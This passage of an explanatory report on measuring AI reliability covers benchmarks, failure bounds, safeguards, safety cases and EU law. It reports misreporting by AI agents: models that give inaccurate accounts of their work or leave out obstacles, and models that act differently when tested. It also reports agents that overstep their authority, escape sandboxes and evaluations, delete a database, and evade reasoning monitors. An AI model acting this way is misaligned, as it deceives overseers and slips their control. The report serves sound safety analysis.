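The τ-bench results are imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. At 80% accuracy, the choice of tasks alone can easily shift the result by 8 percentage points, and rerunning the same tasks does little to reduce that error. Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B would get an average outcome consistency of 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to zero.

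Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness, because it is older than most of the models whose behaviour it assessed.

They also argue that their metrics could have revealed, before release, the weaknesses behind several well-known failures, such as an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent. This is plausible, but they chose the relevant metric for each case with hindsight and did not test the pre-release versions of those products.

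### Whether AI has become more reliable

The finding seems to contradict the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "have generally become more reliable" since January 2025. They added that hallucinations and many other failures had become less likely, but that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

Much of the conflict disappears because the two statements are about different things. Bengio and colleagues describe how often systems fail, while Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from the success rate. If an agent's chance of success rises from 10% to 50% on every task, it fails far less often, but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 because nobody can predict whether a given attempt will succeed when both outcomes are equally likely.

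The robustness metrics have a similar effect. If an old agent scores 40% normally and 30% on reworded requests, and a new one scores 80% and 60%, both have a prompt robustness of 0.75, even though the new agent succeeds twice as often on reworded requests. An agent that failed every task and correctly reported no confidence in its work would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability.

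Measures of accuracy and reliability are not fully independent. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1, but at 90% it must be at least 0.64 and at 99% at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones.

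The evidence also comes from different tasks. Bengio and colleagues used a chart of scores on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, to show progress on factual recall. A model can get better at answering such questions without getting better at following the same plan twice. They described reliability evaluations of agents as limited and lacking standardisation, so their general statement is not strong evidence about agents.

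The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because it compares progress on two different scales. Resistance to faults and to format changes makes up two-ninths of the overall reliability score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so those parts had little room to rise. The low outcome consistency of models released as late as 2026 is better evidence of a problem, since it doesn't depend on comparing rates of progress.

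Rarer failures help a user who reads every draft before sending it, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone also needs to know which tasks will fail. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

### How much a failure-free test shows

For some uses, even an excellent average isn't enough, and the buyer wants to know that a serious failure is very rare. If a product fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

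*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A product that passes *n* trials without failing therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. For example, a product that fails once in 100 uses still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials with a clean record.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
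|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 474,000 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the earlier trials tested a different version of the product, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

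Aircraft certification aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, according to Rabanser and colleagues. A single aircraft would have to fly more than 340,000 years without such a failure to show this rate by testing alone. Aviation standards therefore also require makers to specify the operating conditions and provide other evidence that the software is sound.

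A popular chatbot can have 300,000 conversations in a day, but somebody has to mark them to measure how often it fails. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person. The marking also has to be extremely accurate. If markers wrongly reject one good conversation in 1,000, they will report about 300 failures even if there were none. Automatic checks can replace human markers for tasks such as arithmetic, but not for summaries of a patient's night.

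### Why representative trials are hard to find

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the trials resemble the product's actual use. Michigan's hospital records met this condition for the sepsis model, but someone testing a general-purpose product has to decide which requests to include and how many of each.

Running the same requests many times adds little evidence about how a product will handle new ones. A tester might write 100 requests and run each 3,000 times, for a total of 300,000 trials. If the product always fails on 1% of the kinds of request that users make, there is still a 37% chance that none of the 100 belongs to that 1%. So even if every trial succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for new requests is about 3%, the same as for 100 trials, rather than 1 in 100,000.

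Leaving out even a small share of use can spoil a claim about rare failures. If a share *u* of requests is of kinds that the test doesn't cover, all of them might fail, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to know that fewer than 1 request in 100,000 falls outside the test. Nobody can know this about a product whose users keep finding new uses for it. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that people can't foresee and track every reliability issue in general-purpose AI.

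Once a product is in use, the developer can draw a random sample from its logs, which will include uses that no tester would have thought of. This is probably the best available answer to the problem, but the first users have to rely on a product that nobody has tested in this way. Privacy rules may also keep markers from reading the conversations. And because the sample describes past use, a new feature or many new customers can change the mix of requests before the markers have finished.

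Even a test with the right requests may be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If such a model is more careful when a request looks like a test, a clean test record will overstate its reliability with customers.

Rabanser and colleagues didn't adopt the definition used in reliability engineering, which is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. That definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and general-purpose agents currently have none of these. Their metrics can show that one agent is more consistent than another on the same tasks, but not the probability that either will fail within a given period.

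### Mistakes in the tests

When a product is right most of the time, faulty test questions can account for a large share of its apparent errors. Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed 27 of the 300 questions they took from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. This is 9% of the questions, although the text of their paper gives 5%. In SVAMP, another maths set, one question included the fact that there were 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2 as correct.

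The table gives the average number of errors per model before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (maths) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (ambiguous pronouns) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On SVAMP, the models were much more reliable than their scores suggested, because faulty questions caused most of the remaining errors. On the pronoun questions, nearly all the errors were the models' own. A developer could have discovered this difference only by reading the questions.

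Some faults probably remain, because Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They would have missed any question where every model's answer matched a wrong answer key. Since models often share errors, this could happen more often than chance would suggest.

Faulty answer keys distort other measures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were better calibrated on the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will wrongly appear overconfident if the answer key is incorrect.

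Programming benchmarks have had even more serious problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated because models had seen material from it in training. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working code.

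The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. That is still 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could fairly pass any of those, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by then, which left little room to show real progress. A model could score higher by remembering solutions from its training data, but that wouldn't show how it would do on a new project.

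OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This finding is more believable because it contradicted OpenAI's earlier advice, although the company has a commercial interest in how such tests rank its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out. Lassiter and Bent describe this as a general weakness, since benchmarks for agents rarely detect or penalise shortcuts.

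A score can also mislead when every question is sound. GPT-4's bar exam rank, for example, depended heavily on who else was in the comparison. If an exam has 600 first-time candidates and 400 who have failed before, a model that outscores 420 of the first group and 380 of the second beats 80% of all candidates but only 70% of the first-timers. Any claim that a model beats a certain percentage of people depends on the comparison group in the same way.

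### What incident databases count

Records of real failures avoid the artificial conditions of a test. The two best-known general collections are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both gather reports of harm involving AI, mainly from news coverage, and group reports of the same event into one incident.

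An incident in such a database is therefore an event that somebody noticed, connected with AI and thought worth reporting. A chatbot's wrong answer about a headache will rarely be recorded, even if it was dangerous. A faulty update that affects a million people and a single embarrassing reply to a journalist may each count as one incident. The databases also include harms that are not reliability failures because people caused them on purpose, such as fraud using fake videos.

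As with the database of invented court citations, a rising count may reflect wider use or closer attention rather than a higher failure rate. Products could even have become more reliable while the count rose, if use grew faster than failures per use fell.

Comparisons between products have the same problem. In this invented example, the more reliable product has ten times as many reports.

| | Product X | Product Y |
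|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 20 |
| Uses | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Reported incidents per billion uses | 20 | 200 |
| Share of harmful failures reported | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful failures per million uses | 20 | 2,000 |

If product Y has ten times as many reports per use as product X, but press attention makes failures of X ten times as likely to be reported, then Y actually fails 100 times as often per use. Incident databases usually contain neither the number of uses nor the share of failures that people report.

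Pan and colleagues conclude that incident reports without usage totals can help classify the causes of failures but can't give failure rates. They want registries to publish how widely each system is used, for example in hours of work or numbers of tool calls. Researchers who study self-driving cars can already divide failures by miles driven.

A general-purpose product has no unit as natural as a mile. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks, but one makes 10 tool calls per task and the other 100, the second appears ten times as reliable per call. Tasks are a better unit for this comparison, but a registry that counts them would have to either weight them or treat a one-line email and a week of programming as equal.

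Failures in the field also come in clusters. One bad update can cause hundreds of failures in a week, followed by months with few. Pan and colleagues point out that the usual statistical models for counts understate the uncertainty when failures cluster, so an apparent jump may reflect a single cause.

Despite these limits, incident reports can reveal failures that no tester had thought of. A single well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, and a developer can use it to decide what to test next. To find out how common the failure is, the developer has to count both failures and uses in the product's logs. Anthropic could calculate the share of requests affected by its misrouting fault because it knew the total number of requests, while outsiders had only users' complaints.

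## Reducing failures and showing that a product is fit for use

A developer who knows how a product fails can intervene before it accepts a request, while it works or after its release. No single safeguard is dependable, so developers combine several, which they call defence in depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to that year's International AI Safety Report, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a failure gets through only where the holes line up.

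### Narrowing what the product accepts

The earliest safeguard is a filter that rejects requests that the product handles badly or that nobody has tested. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant receives 1,000 questions, 900 about common medicines and 100 about untested subjects, such as doses for premature babies. It gets 2% of the common questions and 30% of the untested ones wrong, for a total of 48 errors. If a filter blocks 90 of the untested questions and mistakenly blocks 45 of the common ones, about 20 errors remain.

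The filter also withholds about 107 correct answers. Using the filter is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, which is probably true for questions about doses but not for questions about opening hours.

A better model can ease this trade-off. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones. The claim rests on the company's own comparison, which covers requests for help with things like fraud. Honest questions that a model answers badly are harder to filter, because their wording doesn't distinguish them from questions it answers well.

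### Checking the output

Ordinary software can detect some wrong answers. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, or compare a dose with the maximum in the medicine's official leaflet. These checks don't share the model's weaknesses, but they catch only the errors somebody thought of. A dose below the maximum will pass even if it is too high for a patient with kidney disease.

Where no rule is adequate, a developer can have a second model check the first. If the first model errs on 10% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all cases contain an undetected error. If the checker shares weaknesses with the first model and therefore misses 60% of the errors, the figure rises to 6%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases if the checker also rejects 5% of correct answers.

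| | Checker misses 10% of errors | Checker misses 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 60 |
| Correct answers rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 67% | 47% |

The checker with shared weaknesses is also more annoying to work with, because more than half of the answers it rejects are fine. Staff who review the rejected answers may start approving them without much thought.

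Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps. Suppose five-ninths of the errors can't be detected by any checker built on the same model, and each checker misses 10% of the rest. One checker then misses 60% of all errors, as in the table. A second checker reduces the errors that get through from 6% of cases to 5.6%, and no number of further checkers could reduce them below 5.5%. A rule, a database or a person might catch some of the errors that all these checkers miss. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the agents' reliabilities.

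OpenAI's results suggest how a checker can become less useful. According to the developer site Tenten, the company measured how often its models did unintended things while operating a computer, with and without an automated safeguard called Auto-Review.

| | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review | Share of failures that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 75% |

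If Auto-Review had been as effective on Astra as on Sol, it would have cut the failure rate from 2.4% to about 0.5%, instead of 1.8%. Astra may no longer make the obvious mistakes that Auto-Review used to catch, in which case better training and better checking partly removed the same failures. The small effect may also be partly due to chance, because in a test of 500 tasks, 2.4% would be 12 failures and 1.8% would be 9. Astra was still much safer than Sol with or without the checker, but a developer who had measured Auto-Review on Sol would have overestimated its effect on Astra.

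### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A product can pass a question to a person when its confidence is low. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and asks for help.

The benefit of handing over low-confidence cases depends on whether those cases are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a product would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and it hands over the 200 it is least sure of. If those 200 contain 70 of the errors, the error rate in the remaining 800 falls below 4%. If confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, the 200 contain about 20 of them, and the error rate in the remaining 800 stays at about 10%. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence was close to chance at identifying errors on customer service tasks.

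Referring 200 cases to a person at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours of staff time, and the person may still accept a wrong answer that reads well. How much such referrals help in practice is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2025 supplement that important gaps remained in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers release new models too quickly for anyone to evaluate them under realistic conditions.

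### Limiting permissions and making actions reversible

An agent that acts without asking can do only as much damage as its access allows. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token with far more access than its task required. Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a login for software). They want separate controls that the agent can't waive to enforce these restrictions, because an instruction in a prompt is only more input to the model.

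Tenten recommends giving agents read-only access by default and requiring separate permission to write, delete, deploy software or send messages outside the company. It also recommends that passwords expire quickly and that a person approve any irreversible action after seeing its target and expected effect.

These limits work whatever caused the agent's mistake, so they are a good complement to better training. But agents can get around them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

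A company can't always undo an action either. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a customer forget another customer's medical details. Holding outgoing messages for ten minutes would give somebody a chance to stop them, but it would also delay every correct message. Approvals have a similar drawback, because a manager who gets 50 requests a day will probably read the first few carefully and click through the rest.

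### Releasing in stages

Bengio and colleagues suggest piloting a system in a limited, isolated environment before deploying it widely. After the pilot, a staged release gives the product to a small share of users first, so fewer people encounter any failure the tests missed.

If a fault spoils 1 answer in 10,000 and a product gives a million answers a day, a full release produces 100 bad answers on the first day, while a release to 1% of users produces one. But the developer still has to notice the fault. If users report only 1 bad answer in 20, the first report from the smaller release will take about 20 days on average, and a developer who expands the release every week will have exposed many more people to the fault by then. In 2025, both Anthropic's faulty changes to Claude and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o got through trials with small groups.

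A developer can also simulate a product's deployment before releasing it. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal tasks from its programming tool, Codex. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of unintended behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Such a simulation puts no customers at risk and uses tasks that people wanted done. Its weakness is that OpenAI's staff ask for different things than, for example, a pharmacy's customers.

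### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release protect users only if a bad result can stop the release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

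Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, despite its fault, the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The improvement and the fault may be related. An agent that finds it lacks access to a file can stop and ask, which may look lazy, or find another way in, which may exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance as a trade-off.

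OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that a release test can change a decision. It is weaker evidence of the tests' quality. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's original report didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a rival's model would have passed.

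The case also shows that one version's test results guarantee little about the next version. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported results from a new test based on a July incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

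Even for GPT-6 Astra, the perfect score covered only one kind of situation. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI acknowledges in an addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

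OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back 6.1. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept some decline in the accuracy of a model's reports, although the public can't tell how much.

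### Monitoring and rolling back

Monitoring can reveal failures that appear only in use, and rolling back to an earlier version can stop them from recurring. How much harm this prevents depends on how long it takes to both detect a failure and stop it. When OpenAI's agent got past the restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. An automatic stop would have saved much more time than a faster detector, but it would also interrupt useful work whenever there was a false alarm.

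OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company thus set a stricter limit on what the agents could do instead of relying only on catching them sooner.

Monitors can also become less effective as models change. A common way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. A record of deletions, payments and network connections doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, but it may reveal a harmful action only after the agent has taken it.

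Rolling back has drawbacks too. The old version may lack a fix that some customers need, and other customers may have rewritten their prompts for the new one. Rolling back also doesn't help a patient who has already followed bad advice.

### A safety case for a medication assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains why the safeguards are sufficient together, so it can show that a product is fit for use when a list of safeguards can't. The table outlines a safety case for an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. All the figures are invented.

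| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 conversation in 1,000 contains advice that could seriously harm the patient |
| Operating domain | Adults in one country who ask in English about 200 common medicines; no pregnancies, children or overdoses |
| Argument | A filter sends questions outside this domain to a pharmacist or emergency services. For the rest, the assistant asks about other medicines and illnesses, answers from current official leaflets, and can't recommend a dose above the leaflet's maximum |
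| Evidence | Pharmacists found no seriously harmful advice in 6,000 test conversations inside the domain. The filter stopped all 300 test questions from outside it. About 5% of real questions fall outside it |
| Weakest link | The assumption that patients in the test describe themselves as real patients do |

The evidence just about supports the claim. With no failures in 6,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate inside the domain is 0.05%. With no misses in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of outside questions the filter misses is 1%. Since 5% of questions come from outside, the filter would wrongly let through at most 0.05% of all conversations. Even if all of those ended in harmful advice, the total would be at most 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%.

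Writing the calculation down lets the developer see what could make it wrong. If parents started asking about their children's medicines and the share of outside questions rose to 20%, the upper bound would rise to about 2.4 in 1,000, even with no change to the assistant. The developer therefore has to keep measuring that share after release.

The weakest assumption, that the test conversations resemble real ones, is harder to quantify. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the test's writers always mention the warfarin, the assistant may pass all 6,000 conversations and still fail a patient who forgets to mention it or calls it "my heart pill". More conversations by the same writers wouldn't reveal this. The developer would need tests with real patients, who leave out important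 information as participants did in the Oxford trial.

Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "reliability case", which also lists the changes that call for new tests, such as a revised leaflet in this example. Their standard for answers is stricter than the skeleton's because they count a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning was invalid. An assistant that rightly warns against ibuprofen, but only because it has confused warfarin with another drug, may give dangerous advice to the next patient.

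The developer usually writes the safety case and wants to sell the product, so the main risk is that they will collect evidence for a conclusion they already hold. An independent reviewer with access to the test conversations could challenge the argument's weakest point, but only if the developer has stated that weakness honestly or the reviewer knows the subject well enough to find it.

### The system-safety criticism

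*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, argues that the report confuses safety with the reliability of models. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that Nancy Leveson pioneered. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of software, people, procedures and organisations. A model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because its effects depend on the rest of that system.

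Dobbe argues that reliability isn't sufficient for safety, since accidents can happen even when every component works. His example is accurate facial recognition used by someone who wants to marginalise a group of people, but that is a case of misuse. Pan and colleagues give a better example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is a mistake, though no component appears to have failed.

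The second claim is that high reliability isn't necessary. Forecasts from AI weather models are sometimes wrong, but flight crews can tolerate this because they get real-time measurements and are trained to respond to sudden changes. A company could make a product safer in the same way, by improving what happens after a wrong answer.

He also objects to relying on users to catch errors. Developers know that their models make things up, but a layperson often can't tell when they do. Asking users to check everything can make them what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

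Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and then patch the problems with more software, until nobody fully understands what the product should and shouldn't do. For many critical uses, he would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse. This argument is strong for a job as well defined as checking a dose, but weaker when the job includes understanding a worried patient's own words, which simple models do badly.

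### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It begins by identifying the losses that people want to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a patient taking two medicines that interact.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what can influence the patient's treatment and what information each of them gets back. For the medication assistant, it would include the patient, the assistant, the pharmacist and the company that sets the rules for referrals.

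They then ask how each control action could cause a hazard. The method covers four possibilities, applied here to referring a patient to the pharmacist.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The assistant answers a question about an overdose itself |
| Somebody takes it when it causes a hazard | It puts a patient with chest pain in the pharmacist's queue instead of telling her to call an ambulance |
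| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant recommends a dose first and refers the patient afterwards |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The referral disappears when the patient closes the chat |

In the last step, the analysts look for the causes. A referral might be late because of a model error, or because the pharmacist goes home at six and nobody else reads the queue. In the second case, the assistant sent the referral and the queue stored it, so a test of either would find nothing wrong. The remedy could be as simple as telling patients after six to phone another service.

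STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this happens, and a company needs such estimates to choose a design. If the pharmacist can handle 60 referrals a day and the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, a referral rate of 5% is manageable. At 15%, 90 patients a day will have to wait, which makes the safeguard itself a hazard. Even Dobbe's weather example depends on how often forecasts are wrong. If they were badly wrong on most flights, aviation would have to plan without them.

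Component failure rates are necessary but can't establish safety alone. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can show which failures matter and which conditions a test needs to include. Failure rates then help show whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### Whether any combination is enough for critical uses

In January 2025, Bengio reported that no method for reducing hallucinations was fail-proof, and that there was no robust evidence on how well these methods worked. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote more broadly that new training methods and access to tools often made failures less likely, but that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains".

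OpenAI's later results show progress but don't overturn this. With both better training and Auto-Review, GPT-6 Astra still behaved in unintended ways in 1.8% of cases on the computer-use test, or 18 in 1,000. The claim about the medication assistant allowed for only one harmful conversation in 1,000. The comparison is loose, because not every unintended action is harmful, but a 1.8% rate would be hard to accept for work where a single unintended action could kill someone.

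One could object that "ensures" is too strict a standard, since no method ensures that an aircraft won't crash. Critical industries accept a risk when there is good evidence that it is low enough. To meet that standard, a developer would have to set a numerical target for a particular critical use and show that its whole product meets it. OpenAI's figures are failure rates on its own tests. They are useful evidence, but most of the argument would still have to be made.

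A company can also lower the reliability it needs from the model. The medication assistant could use a language model only to work out which medicine the patient means, ask her to confirm the name, and then display the dosing instructions from the official leaflet. The model could still pick the wrong medicine, but it could no longer invent a dose, and the patient would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong name.

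## Legal duties when the intended use is open-ended

A safety case is an argument that a product is safe for a stated use, and product law also usually starts from a stated use. A ladder maker can specify household use, print a maximum load on the ladder and test it at that load. If somebody uses the ladder as a bridge across a stream, the maker can reply that it was not intended for that.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't draw that line so easily. Its customers may write birthday cards, rank job applicants or ask about drug doses, and the law treats these uses very differently. Most risk management for general-purpose AI is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but the EU has passed two relevant laws. The AI Act sets duties that a company must meet before anyone suffers harm, based mainly on the use the company intends. The Product Liability Directive gives people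 a right to compensation after they are harmed, and it also takes account of uses the company could have foreseen.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment.

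The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose under the AI Act as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Performance therefore depends on the provider's intention, not the user's, and the provider's advertising is evidence of that intention.

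Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An assistant sold "for all your office work" would therefore probably count as high-risk even if the company never mentions hiring. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it.

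The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment and legal research. The presumption seems fair to a company that advertises those uses but harder on one that mentioned only "office work", although that company can still clearly exclude hiring in all its materials. Safeguards in the product can also help. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against being used to influence elections. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

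### What accuracy a high-risk system needs

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use the systems. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions.

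Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. For a sepsis alarm, a provider could state an AUC and the definition of sepsis behind it. For a general-purpose assistant, one overall figure could mislead. Suppose an office makes 1,000 requests, 950 for letters and 50 for rankings of job applicants. If 99% of the letters and 70% of the rankings are acceptable, the overall figure is 97.6%, but the law applies because of the rankings. Even the 70% would be hard to establish, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

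Article 15 leaves much of this to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

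| High-risk systems | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Developers replace the models in general-purpose products so often that the exemption may not last long, though it isn't clear which replacements count as significant design changes.

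### When a customer changes the purpose

Suppose a developer sells an assistant for customer service, and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose. The agency then has to meet the accuracy duties for a model it didn't build.

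The developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the agency comply by supplying technical documents, giving access for testing and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". The 2026 amendments spelled out this last duty, which is especially useful for reliability. For example, the developer may already know that the model's answers change when a prompt gets longer, while the agency would have to discover this on real applicants. The amendments also allow fines for breaching the duty to help.

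A developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. Under this rule and the draft guidelines, there are three possible results when the agency starts ranking applicants.

| How the developer sold the assistant | Provider of the ranking system | Developer's duty to help the agency |
|---|---|---|
| For any office work, with nothing excluded | Developer, because the assistant was high-risk from the start | None under this rule, but it has a provider's full duties |
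| For customer service, with no mention of hiring | Agency | Yes |
| With a clear and consistent ban on high-risk uses | Agency | No |

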